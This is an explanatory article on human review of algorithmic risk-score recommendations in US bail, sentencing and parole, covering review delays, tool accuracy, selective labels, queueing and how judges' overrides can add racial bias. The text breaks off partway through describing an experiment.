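# Human review of algorithmic recommendations: the delay and the bias it can add

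## What human review of an algorithmic recommendation is

Human review of an algorithmic recommendation means that a person must approve, change or reject an action proposed based on a score before the action takes effect. In criminal justice, this is a risk score, a number or category indicating how likely someone is to be rearrested, miss court or reoffend. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. Hospitals, emergency dispatchers and child protection agencies also review such recommendations, but researchers have measured the effects most closely in American criminal courts, where the tools are common. Close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one for people awaiting trial in 2019, according to a survey cited in the *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt these tools.

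### From arrest to release

New Jersey is a good first example because it largely replaced cash bail in 2017 and its courts publish their timings. Suppose police there arrest a man for theft. They take his fingerprints at the station, and under the Attorney General's *AG Directive 2016-6* (2016), police and prosecutors see a preliminary risk score before anyone decides what kind of complaint to issue. He goes home with a court date if he receives a complaint-summons, or to jail if he receives a complaint-warrant, which a judicial officer must approve. In 2023, 37 percent of defendants received a complaint-warrant.

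The New Jersey Legislature's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) requires court staff to complete the risk assessment and draw up a release recommendation while the defendant is in jail. New Jersey has automated the calculation. In most places, according to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, staff look up each factor in local databases.

Then he waits for a judge. The court has 48 hours from his arrival in jail to hold a first appearance and decide on release. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that judges met that deadline more than 97 percent of the time between 2022 and 2024, and decided within 24 hours in more than three quarters of cases. Those figures exclude defendants whom prosecutors asked to hold until trial. Those defendants usually get a detention hearing within five to seven days and stay in jail until then, even if the judge eventually releases them.

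Reviewers spend very little of this time deliberating. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the procedure in Kentucky in the early 2010s. A court officer interviewed the arrested person, worked out the score and presented the case to a judge, usually by telephone, within 24 hours of booking. The judge decided in a few minutes. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer, and a court can shorten the wait by paying for more reviewers. New Jersey's judges, for example, hear these cases six days a week, including holidays.

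Strictly, review delay runs from when the recommendation is ready to when the reviewed decision takes effect. New Jersey's 24 and 48 hours start earlier, when the jail admits the person, so they also include the time staff spend on the assessment. Without review, low-scoring people could go home before their first appearance in court, but most would still need that hearing. A judge also uses it to tell people the charges and their rights, and it triggers the right to a lawyer.

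Other places allow much longer waits. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a jurisdiction that combines the judicial check on the grounds for a warrantless arrest with other early proceedings must hold the hearing within 48 hours. The Court noted that the county's two-day rule had excluded weekends and holidays, so a person could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The ruling concerns the grounds for arrest and sets no deadline for a decision on release. Florida requires a first appearance within 24 hours; Louisiana allows 72, also excluding weekends and holidays, according to Nolo's *Arraignment*, a legal guide. *Ending Injustice* (Metzger, Hoeffel and colleagues, 2021) counted 33 states with no clear timeline, only phrases such as "without unnecessary delay". In the worst case it describes, Jessica Jauch spent 90 days in a Mississippi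 jail before her first appearance because the local court met four times a year, and the prosecutor later dropped every charge.

McKay (2025) writes in *Who decides?* that people can lose their jobs after a few days in jail, and that jail also makes conviction more likely because people in custody plead guilty more often. The Bail Project, a campaign group, says in *Why people sit in jail for days before their first bail hearing* that some people wait longer for a hearing than they would have served if convicted.

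Delaying a first appearance also costs the public money. In *Ending Injustice*, the Deason Center, a Texas research centre, put the average cost of jail at $93 per person per day in 2017. It gave the example of a hypothetical jurisdiction that arrests 100 people a day and releases 70 of them at first appearance. Holding that appearance at 24 hours instead of 72 would save 140 days in jail for each day's arrests, or about $13,000 at the average cost. The real saving would be smaller, since a jail's building and most of its staff cost the same when one bed empties.

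### Sentencing and parole

The same arrangement recurs later in a case. A judge may receive a score before choosing between prison and a community sentence, or before setting the length of a term. A parole board may also receive one before deciding whether to release someone from prison early.

Sentencing and parole decisions take longer than bail decisions. Sentencing in a serious case often comes weeks after conviction, while a probation officer prepares a report, and parole hearings come months or years into a term. The time that review adds is harder to isolate than in bail, because the court or board would have to hold its hearing with or without a score. The harm from a delay depends on where the person waits. A convicted defendant who is free until sentencing loses little, but a prisoner whom the board would have released loses a day of liberty for every day the hearing is delayed.

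### Prediction, recommendation and decision

People often use the word "algorithm" for the whole process, which hides the step between prediction and recommendation. A prediction is an estimate, such as a person's chance of missing court. A recommendation attaches an action to that estimate, and somebody has to choose which action goes with each level of risk. Albright calls this a normative mapping and points out that the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations.

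The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) shows how much choice goes into that mapping. Only some of its twelve steps use the risk scores. If a defendant's scores lead to release with one phone call a month, but his charge falls under the state's No Early Release Act, which covers the most serious violent offences, the recommendation moves up a level and he must also report in person every month. Certain weapons charges raise it again. A top score on either risk scale produces a provisional recommendation against release, but if the charge is too minor for the law to permit detention, the framework changes this to supervised release. In each case, policy decisions about charges, some of them written into statute, change the recommendation while the defendant's estimated risk stays the same.

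The decision comes last and belongs to the judge. Albright arranges the possible relations between algorithm and decision-maker into four settings:

| Setting | What the judge receives | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Case information | The judge's decision |
| Score only | Case information and a risk score | The judge's decision |
| Score with recommendation | Case information, a risk score and a proposed action | The judge's decision |
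| Binding rule | Nothing to decide | A rule applied to the score |

Judges can override a recommendation but not a score alone, which is a forecast and doesn't propose a decision. Automatic release, in which people with low scores are released without a judge's decision, is a binding rule. Much of the research showing that algorithms outperform judges compares a binding rule with no algorithm at all, and Albright objects that courts rarely face that choice. The difference between a score alone and a score with a recommendation also matters. When Kentucky added recommendations to the scores its judges already had, their bail decisions changed.

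In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) express the distinction in notation. Y is the outcome, such as a rearrest. The tool's forecast is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative facts missing from the data and ε for noise, which includes vivid cues with little or no predictive value and effects such as fatigue. The judge then makes a decision D, which may also reflect aims unrelated to forecasting.

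They draw three separate research questions from this: how well the tool predicts Y, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens to D when judges receive its output as advice. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, a tool can predict better than judges and still change nothing in court because the judges ignore it.

U and ε are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under noise (ε), but a judge with a few minutes per case probably could not reliably tell the two apart.

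### The PSA, COMPAS and their accuracy

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of two tools that come up often in this research, scores people awaiting trial on nine recorded factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that different subsets of these factors produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a flag for a new violent arrest. Each locality must write its own table linking scores to release conditions.

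COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product, and its maker does not publish the formula. R Street Institute (2023), a US think tank, lists its broad categories as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. *Psychological AI* gives figures of more than 130 variables and over a million defendants. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine learning model, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. They add that most tools in use come from older statistical methods, not machine learning.

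Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.70, the tool ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, a systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and called the results typically good to excellent. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people, and called performance poor to moderate. These descriptions differ more than the AUCs do. Under the bands quoted in R Street Institute's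 *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, an AUC of at least 0.64 is good and one of at least 0.71 is excellent. Fazel and colleagues chose not to use such bands because the published cut-offs disagree.

The review's more serious criticism is of the studies themselves. Fourteen of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias, and only one of the 16 tested COMPAS. An AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, not whether people with a stated 30 percent risk reoffend 30 percent of the time. Only two of the 36 studies reviewed checked this, both for a tool used with sexual offenders, and in one the tool had predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

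Among people New Jersey released in 2021 to 2023, 11 to 13 percent of those with the lowest PSA score for new arrests faced a new charge before their case ended or the follow-up period ran out. Among those with the highest score, 58 to 66 percent did. The PSA does rank people by risk, but at least a third of those with the highest score had no new charge.

### Why institutions want a reviewer, and what can go wrong

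One reason follows from U. The PSA doesn't include the strength of the evidence or a defendant's juvenile record, but judges may consider both, as the New Jersey Judiciary's *Myth v. Fact* (2023) tells the public. Another is that risk is seldom the only consideration. A sentencing judge also has to consider deterrence and what punishment the crime deserves. The choice of what to predict is itself a value judgment, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues, so a reviewer may accept the forecast and still disagree with the recommendation.

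Institutions also want someone to be answerable for outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as tracing, which means that an outcome should be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Several legal regimes require human oversight. The same work warns that case-by-case approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload.

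Rubber-stamping can be a symptom of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other information that should have led the person to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Neither can be identified from how often a judge agrees with a tool, because a judge who follows 95 percent of recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny or may have found good grounds to depart from only 5 percent.

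Added bias is a difference between groups in final decisions that is absent from the recommendations and arises from how people review them. If 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score and are all recommended for release, but judges release 90 of the white defendants and 80 of the Black defendants, the gap of ten arose at review. Albright found a gap of this type in Kentucky. Bias in the score is separate and exists before review. For example, past arrests partly reflect where police patrol, and a tool can carry that into its recommendations. A gap at review doesn't prove prejudice, because the two groups might differ in facts missing from the data. To rule that out, a researcher would want to know whether the overrides were correct, which is often impossible to find out.

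### The selective labels problem

Courts can learn whether a defendant would reoffend on release only by releasing them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants with identical records. A judge releases 60 and overrides the recommendation for the other 40, who stay in jail. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60, or one in five.

If the judge chose the 40 by something uninformative, such as their posture, then about 8 of them would have been rearrested if released, and the judge jailed 32 people who would not have been. If the judge instead relied on credible threats in the police file, perhaps 24 of the 40 would have been rearrested, and the overrides look far more defensible. The court's records are identical in both cases. Without further assumptions, the rearrest rate from releasing everyone could be anywhere between 12 and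 52 percent.

The gap affects the tools as well as the judges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates risk among people whom a judge already thought fit to release, not among everyone arrested. New Jersey's rearrest rates are limited in the same way, because they cover only the top-scoring defendants whom judges let out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) treats it as the core difficulty in testing AI advice, because the data come from the decisions that the advice should improve.

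Researchers have partial remedies. The simplest is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, which means assuming that judges know nothing useful beyond the record. A better one uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose the stricter judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom police rearrest 12, and a more lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom police rearrest 20. The 20 extra releases led to 8 extra rearrests, a rate of 40 percent, which is twice the rate among the stricter judge's 60. This method works only if the lenient judge would also have released nearly everyone the stricter judge did. It also leaves out the 20 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for when judges act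 on facts outside the data. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to how they would behave.

The problem does not affect all overrides equally. The outcome becomes visible when a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain, but never when a judge detains someone against a recommendation to release. McKay notes that judges face the same imbalance, because anyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a new crime, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have come to court.

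## When review helps or harms in theory

Courts usually cannot tell whether a particular override was right, but it is still possible to work out how good a reviewer must be for review to be worth its cost. A reviewer corrects some wrong recommendations, overturns some right ones and makes every case wait. A simple formula puts these effects on one scale:

Net gain per case = L[e·s − (1 − e)·f] − c·W − k

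Inside the brackets, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, s is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns. L is the loss from one error. Outside the brackets, c is the loss from an hour's delay, W is the number of hours a case waits, and k is the staff cost of reviewing it.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases (e = 0.2), and a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong recommendations (s = 0.4) and overturns 10 percent of the right ones (f = 0.1). The reviewer fixes 8 of the 20 errors but creates 8 new ones among the 80 right recommendations. The number of errors is unchanged, before counting any delay or staff cost. The reviewer is four times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but the tool makes four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones,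 so the fixes and the new errors are equal in number.

Review reduces errors only if s/f, the rate at which the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations divided by the rate for right ones, is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the tool's error rate. A better tool is therefore harder to improve on. In New Jersey, about one in eight released people with the lowest score for new arrests faced a new charge. If a new charge means that release was an error, a judge reviewing release recommendations for this group would have to reject wrong ones at seven times the rate of right ones to avoid adding errors. For detention recommendations, a ratio of two would be enough, because at least a third of released people with the highest score had no new charge. Delay also harms this group less, because those whom the judge detains would have stayed in jail anyway. These figures are rough because they cover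 only people whom judges chose to release, but they suggest that review is easier to justify for a recommendation to detain than for one to release.

Delay makes review even harder to justify. If the reviewer in the example corrected 60 percent of wrong recommendations instead of 40, review would remove a net 4 errors per 100 cases. It would then be justified only if avoiding one error were worth more than the delay and staff time of reviewing 25 cases.

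The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose all 100 recommendations in the original example were for release. The reviewer then jails 16 people, 8 of whom would have offended and 8 of whom would not. Someone who thinks a crime by a released defendant is three times as bad as jailing someone who would not have offended will see a clear gain, and someone with the opposite weights will see a clear loss. The formula also has no term for accountability, which is one of the main reasons institutions want a reviewer. Part of e is bad luck, because some people with a 10 percent risk do offend and often nobody could have picked them out. This limits how high s can go.

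Treating c as constant is another simplification. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also uses a fixed cost per review and a cost for congestion, but its congestion cost can rise more and more steeply as the queue grows. The harm from time in jail could plausibly rise in a similar way, since someone may lose a job on the third day that they would have kept after one.

### Queues and sittings

Decisions can take a long time even when each review is short, because cases wait in a queue. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average of λ per hour, and a single reviewer can complete an average of μ reviews per hour, with some reviews taking longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then W = 1/(μ − λ).

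With a capacity of 10 reviews an hour and 9.5 arrivals, a case takes an average of two hours to get through review, although the review itself takes only six minutes. If the court stops reviewing 21 percent of cases, as it might by releasing low-risk people automatically, a policy Kentucky has tried, arrivals fall to about 7.5 an hour and the average time falls to about 24 minutes. The effect is large because the average time depends on spare capacity, which rises from half a review an hour to two and a half. Raising capacity to 12 reviews an hour instead would have about the same effect. The calculation assumes that the exempted cases take as long to review as the others. If they are quicker, the saving is smaller.

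If cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the queue keeps growing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that the rate at which a tool refers cases must stay below the number of experts multiplied by the rate at which each one decides cases. For an overloaded team, it proposes raising the tool's error tolerance so that it refers fewer cases.

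The wait also depends on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to separate this effect from that of a busy reviewer. In the court with 9.5 arrivals an hour, a case waits 114 minutes on average before the judge turns to it. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would halve to 57 minutes. A few very long cases would lengthen it.

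Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that get past the reviewer and return later as extra work. In one of their examples, a person takes an hour on average to do a task alone and 51 minutes with AI help. Most assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but 15 percent contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes a long time to repair. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The assisted queue becomes shorter than the unassisted one only above roughly three arrivals every four hours. Bail has a rough equivalent, since a mistaken decision can return to court as a request to reconsider.

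A crowded queue also changes how carefully people check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and examines it only if that risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when keeping other cases waiting does more harm. In one calibration, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11 percent to about 33 percent, so the reviewer checks more selectively when there are more errors to catch. In the model this is a rational response to the queue, although it looks like automation bias.

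W, s and f in the net-gain formula are therefore not independent. A reviewer who approves cases without examining them neither corrects nor creates errors, so the bracket shrinks towards zero while the delay and the staff cost remain. This result depends on the reviewer caring about the queue. A reviewer who ignored it would keep checking as before, and the wait would grow instead.

Many reviewers also sit only at fixed times. If arrests come evenly through the day and a judge sits once every 24 hours, the average wait for a sitting is half the interval, or 12 hours. Uneven gaps lengthen the average wait. It is about 15.4 hours for a court that sits at the same hour six days a week, because more people arrive during the 48-hour gap and they also wait longer. Adding a second daily sitting would save far more time than cutting a queue from two hours to 24 minutes. People who are released automatically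 avoid both the queue and the wait for a sitting.

An institution could instead choose case by case what to review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a rule for doing this on social media platforms such as Facebook, which in 2023 reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. The rule sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the tool exceeds the delay that the extra review imposes on other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a longer queue raises the cut-off. Review can be more useful for a category with very mixed content than for borderline posts, because the tool's average for the category is a poor guide to any one post.

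Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers always discover the truth (s = 1 and f = 0 in the formula), but no judge is nearly that accurate. Their rule would also suit a bail court poorly, because a defendant's chance of seeing a judge would depend on how many other people the police had arrested that evening.

### Two ways review can add bias

A single reviewer can treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group. Suppose that, among defendants who would not reoffend, a judge without a tool is lenient towards 60 percent of white defendants and 50 percent of Black defendants. A tool then recommends leniency for 70 percent of each group. If the judge follows it for white defendants and ignores it for Black defendants, the rates become 70 and 50 percent, and the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

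Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask which recommendations could never make a judge's decisions less fair, however selectively the judge follows them. They measure fairness as equal rates of favourable decisions among people who deserve one. They find that, for any given type of case, the advice must be no harsher towards the disadvantaged group than the judge already is, and no more lenient towards the advantaged group. The overall gap between the groups must also be no larger in the recommendations than in the judge's own decisions. In the example, recommending leniency for 55 percent of both groups would meet these conditions, and the gap could not exceed the original ten points whichever recommendations the judge followed.

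The 55 percent rule protects against a wider gap partly by advising less leniency for white defendants who would not reoffend. If the judge already treats the groups equally, the only advice that meets Ge and colleagues' guarantee is a copy of the judge's own decisions. They also prove that sometimes no advice can meet the guarantee while also being fair on its own and at least as accurate as the judge.

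They then simulated different tools for 170 Virginia judges, using sentencing records from 2000 to 2004. A tool designed purely for accuracy worsened fairness for 54 percent of the judges, and a conventionally fair one did so for 14 percent. Their own method worsened it for 2 of the 170 judges, and the harm was negligible. The simulation assumes that judges would follow each new tool in the same pattern as they followed the one Virginia used. Advice of this kind also raises a legal difficulty, because it is tailored to each judge's past decisions and can depend on the defendant's race.

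Added bias can also arise when no reviewer treats anyone unequally. Imagine two judges with 100 defendants each, all with the same score and all with a recommendation for lenient bail. One judge follows the recommendation 80 percent of the time and has a caseload that is 80 percent white. The other follows it 40 percent of the time and has a caseload that is 80 percent Black. Each applies the same rate to everyone:

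| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who follows 80 percent | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Judge who follows 40 percent | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Both judges together | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from where people's cases are heard. Comparing white and Black defendants before the same judge would show no gap, and training either judge to avoid prejudice would not reduce it. If both judges followed the recommendation 60 percent of the time, the gap would disappear. According to Albright, differences of this kind between judges account for most of the racial gap in Kentucky's response to recommendations. She suggests these differences may arise because judges in more racially mixed places feel that a recommendation gives them less political protection. If so, the two mechanisms are harder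 to separate than they appear in the table, because the racial make-up of the population would affect how strictly judges follow the advice.

### Mistaken beliefs about groups

A reviewer can treat people unequally without hostility. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a decision-maker who wants only to be accurate but initially believes that the difference between two groups is larger than it is. They compare a prediction that ignores group membership with one that uses it.

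Suppose a judge believes that, among people with the same record, one group misses court 10 percentage points more often than another, when the true difference is 2 points. The judge can learn the average across both groups from a score that ignores group membership, but not the difference between them, and so goes on assuming 10 points. Separate scores for each group would reduce the error. If the judge gave those scores three times as much weight as the prior belief, the assumed difference would fall to 4 points.

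The ranking reverses when no judge is involved. A rule that used group membership would produce a difference of about 2 points between otherwise identical people, and a rule that ignored it would produce none. Removing group information therefore reduces disparity when the algorithm decides alone, but can leave a larger disparity when a biased person decides with its help. Gillis and colleagues prove that, in large samples, group information makes this person's decisions more accurate and less unequal, so the usual conflict between accuracy and equality does not arise.

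This depends on the judge being open to correction. The model's decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and holds no belief so firmly that data cannot shift it. A judge who preferred to be harsher to one group would not change. Gillis and colleagues also note that there may be other reasons, including legal ones, to exclude protected characteristics from a prediction.

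They tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well other people had done on a maths test. Women had in fact done slightly better. Participants who saw average scores for both sexes combined rated men higher, and those who saw separate averages rated the sexes about equally. In the preliminary analysis, however, when the profiles of men and women matched on age and education, participants who saw the combined averages rated the sexes similarly, and those who saw separate averages rated women higher. The participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to test scores among women, which is a different mistake from the one in the model.

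### Errors that people can see

A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will lean towards harshness, even with an accurate forecast and no prejudice, because a mistaken release can end up in the news while a mistaken detention goes unnoticed.

Albright sets this out in a simple model of bail. A judge chooses between money bail and release without payment, and considers only their own interests. The judge is worse off if a defendant given money bail stays in jail, or if a released defendant misses court or is arrested again. The judge sets money bail when the expected blame for release is greater than the expected harm to the judge from detention.

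For example, suppose a judge counts detention as a loss of 1 unit and visible misconduct as a loss of 5, and half of those with money bail stay in jail. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5, so the judge sets it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, the cut-off doubles to 20 percent. More people then go home without paying, even though the judge's forecast has not changed.

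A recommendation can reduce the blame officials face for a bad outcome, because someone else wrote it. In Kentucky that was the state legislature, so a judge whose decision turned out badly could point to the legislature's policy. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also increase the blame officials face if they go against it. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant with low bail killed six people, and critics objected in part that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

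One test of the model is to add a recommendation to a score that judges already have. If recommendations matter only because they carry information, the addition should make no difference. Kentucky's judges became more lenient after that change, which fits the blame explanation, though it could also fit others, such as judges treating the legislature's recommendation as a signal of what the public wants.

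### When a recommendation pulls too hard

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study how fear of deviating from a recommendation can do harm. In their model, a judge chooses between jail, the safe action, and release, the risky one. The loss is c_I from jailing someone who would have behaved and c_II from releasing someone who offends or misses court. With no recommendation, the best policy is to jail people whose risk is above c_I/(c_I + c_II). If releasing the wrong person is three times as bad as jailing the wrong person, this threshold is 25 percent.

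McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty, Δ_II, which the judge feels only after releasing someone against a recommendation to jail and being proved wrong. When the recommendation is to jail, the judge's threshold becomes c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II). A penalty of 4 on the same scale lowers it to 12.5 percent, so the judge now jails people with risks between 12.5 and 25 percent who should go free. Jailing someone against a recommendation to release can bring a matching penalty, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be weaker in court because the mistake is invisible. They also show that people who feel losses more keenly than gains, and who treat the recommendation as their starting point, will behave the same way without any outside penalty.

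As the penalties grow, judges follow recommendations more often. Their decisions do not improve, and usually get worse, because the judges stop acting on information only they have. In some situations, giving judges any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving them none. This could not happen if judges treated the recommendation purely as evidence and interpreted it correctly.

These results assume that, apart from the penalties, the judge weighs errors as the public would. Albright's model gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose the public's weights are 1 and 3, which imply a threshold of 25 percent, but the judge fears a visible crime enough to give it a weight of 9. Without the tool, the judge jails everyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release lowers the weight of 9 to 3, the judge's threshold rises to 25 percent. In this case the recommendation's influence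 improves the decision, provided that whoever wrote it had the right weights.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose two possible changes to the tool. The first is to make the recommendation that distorts decisions less frequent, which here means recommending jail only at a higher level of risk. The second is to give no recommendation when the tool is unsure, so that the judge has no default to depart from. They prove that with a well-chosen "don't know" option, assisted decisions can be at least as good on average as those of the judge alone or the tool alone. Matching the judge alone is easy, since a tool that never gave a recommendation would do so. The guarantee requires that withholding a recommendation carry no penalty of its own, which might not hold if judges came to read a missing recommendation as a warning.

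### When a person and a tool do better together

The case for review is strongest when the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which two independent numbers, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, determine whether a defendant will offend. The tool has one number and the judge has the other. The defendant will offend if the two add up to 1 or more.

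If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge or the tool, deciding alone, should jail people whose number is above one half, and will be wrong 25 percent of the time. If the judge hears the tool's recommendation before deciding, the best rule changes. After a recommendation to release, the judge should jail only people whose number is above three quarters. After a recommendation to jail, the judge should release only those below one quarter. The error rate then drops to 12.5 percent, half the rate of either alone. In the net-gain formula, this means the judge corrects three quarters of the tool's wrong recommendations and overturns one in twelve of the right ones.

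This judge overrides a quarter of all recommendations and halves the error rate. Suppose another judge also overrides a quarter, but bases those decisions on what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call noise, such as a defendant's demeanour. That judge overturns right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, which raises the error rate from 25 percent to 37.5 percent.

Fear of blame also reduces the gain from review. A judge who is afraid to release anyone the tool recommends jailing will be wrong in 18.75 percent of cases. A judge who always follows the tool will be wrong in 25 percent, as often as the tool itself. The example is also favorable to review, because it assumes that the judge's information is as good as the tool's and doesn't overlap with it. In a bail hearing, much of what the judge considers, such as the charge and the criminal record, is already in the score.

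In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) turn this into a method for designing advice. They divide the result of a recommendation policy into two parts. The triage effect is the result if people followed every recommendation and made their usual decisions where the tool offered none. The response effect is the gain or loss when people depart from that behavior. If the tool gives a recommendation in every case and all errors count equally, the response effect is L[e·s − (1 − e)·f], the first part of the net-gain formula.

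The method assumes that a recommendation either moves a person towards the action it proposes or has no effect, and that it affects the outcome only through the decision. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a judge would release the same person with or without the tool's warning but added stricter supervision because of it.

The best advice often differs from the decision the tool would make on its own, because advising people on cases they already get right adds little, and advice can do damage where they know better. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it did better than people without help and better than the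 best algorithm did alone.

Results like this are less common than the theory might suggest. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together. The combination performed best in only 16. In their own experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess knew the true ability of every applicant, including those whom participants turned down, so they could see where people went wrong and direct the advice there. Bail courts can't do the same because they don't know how the people they jail would have behaved if released.

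## Laboratory and field experiments with human reviewers

Laboratory studies of risk scores avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old cases. Researchers choose defendants whom a court released years ago, so they already know who missed court or faced a new arrest. They ask volunteers to predict what each defendant did, and show a risk score to some volunteers but not to others. They can then see how the score changed predictions, and whether volunteers who disagreed with it were right.

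### Predicting from a short profile

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percent, the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's race, gender, age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates. Some participants also saw a score that Green and Chen had built from all of these facts except race and gender. The score's AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the PSA and COMPAS.

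Each prediction received a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Predicting a 30 percent risk for a defendant scores 0.91 if the predicted event does not happen and 0.51 if it does. Participants averaged 0.756 without the tool's advice and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. The advice closed about three fifths of the gap between participants and the tool, but fewer than a quarter of the people who received it did better than the tool.

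This result is weaker evidence against human review than it looks, because the participants had almost no information to add. The tool had already used every fact in the profile except race and gender, so in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, they had X but no U. The experiment therefore tests whether reviewers make a forecast worse, but not whether a judge who knows something extra would improve one.

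Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate its advice had been on the 25 cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. Nobody told them the outcomes, so they had little basis for judging the tool's accuracy or their own.

Participants also responded differently to the tool depending on the defendant's race. When its score was higher than the average unaided prediction, they moved 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. The score raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference is small, and it was statistically significant only when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately instead of averaging them by defendant.

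Participants' departures from the score produced a slightly larger gap. On average, they predicted 2.4 points more risk than the tool for Black defendants and 0.2 points less for white defendants, which is added bias in predictions. However, once Green and Chen accounted for criminal records, race did not explain these departures. Participants raised their predictions for people with many prior arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted. Black defendants had more of them on average, so a reviewer who counts them again can add a racial gap.

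### Changing how people see the score

Later the same year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether presenting the algorithm's score better would help. They recruited 1,156 people to make bail predictions and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant assessed 40 cases under one of six conditions. One group had no score, and another saw it as a plain number. Of the other four groups, one saw the score already filled in as the default answer, one made their own predictions before seeing it, one received an explanation of which facts had moved it up or down, and one learned the true outcome after each case.

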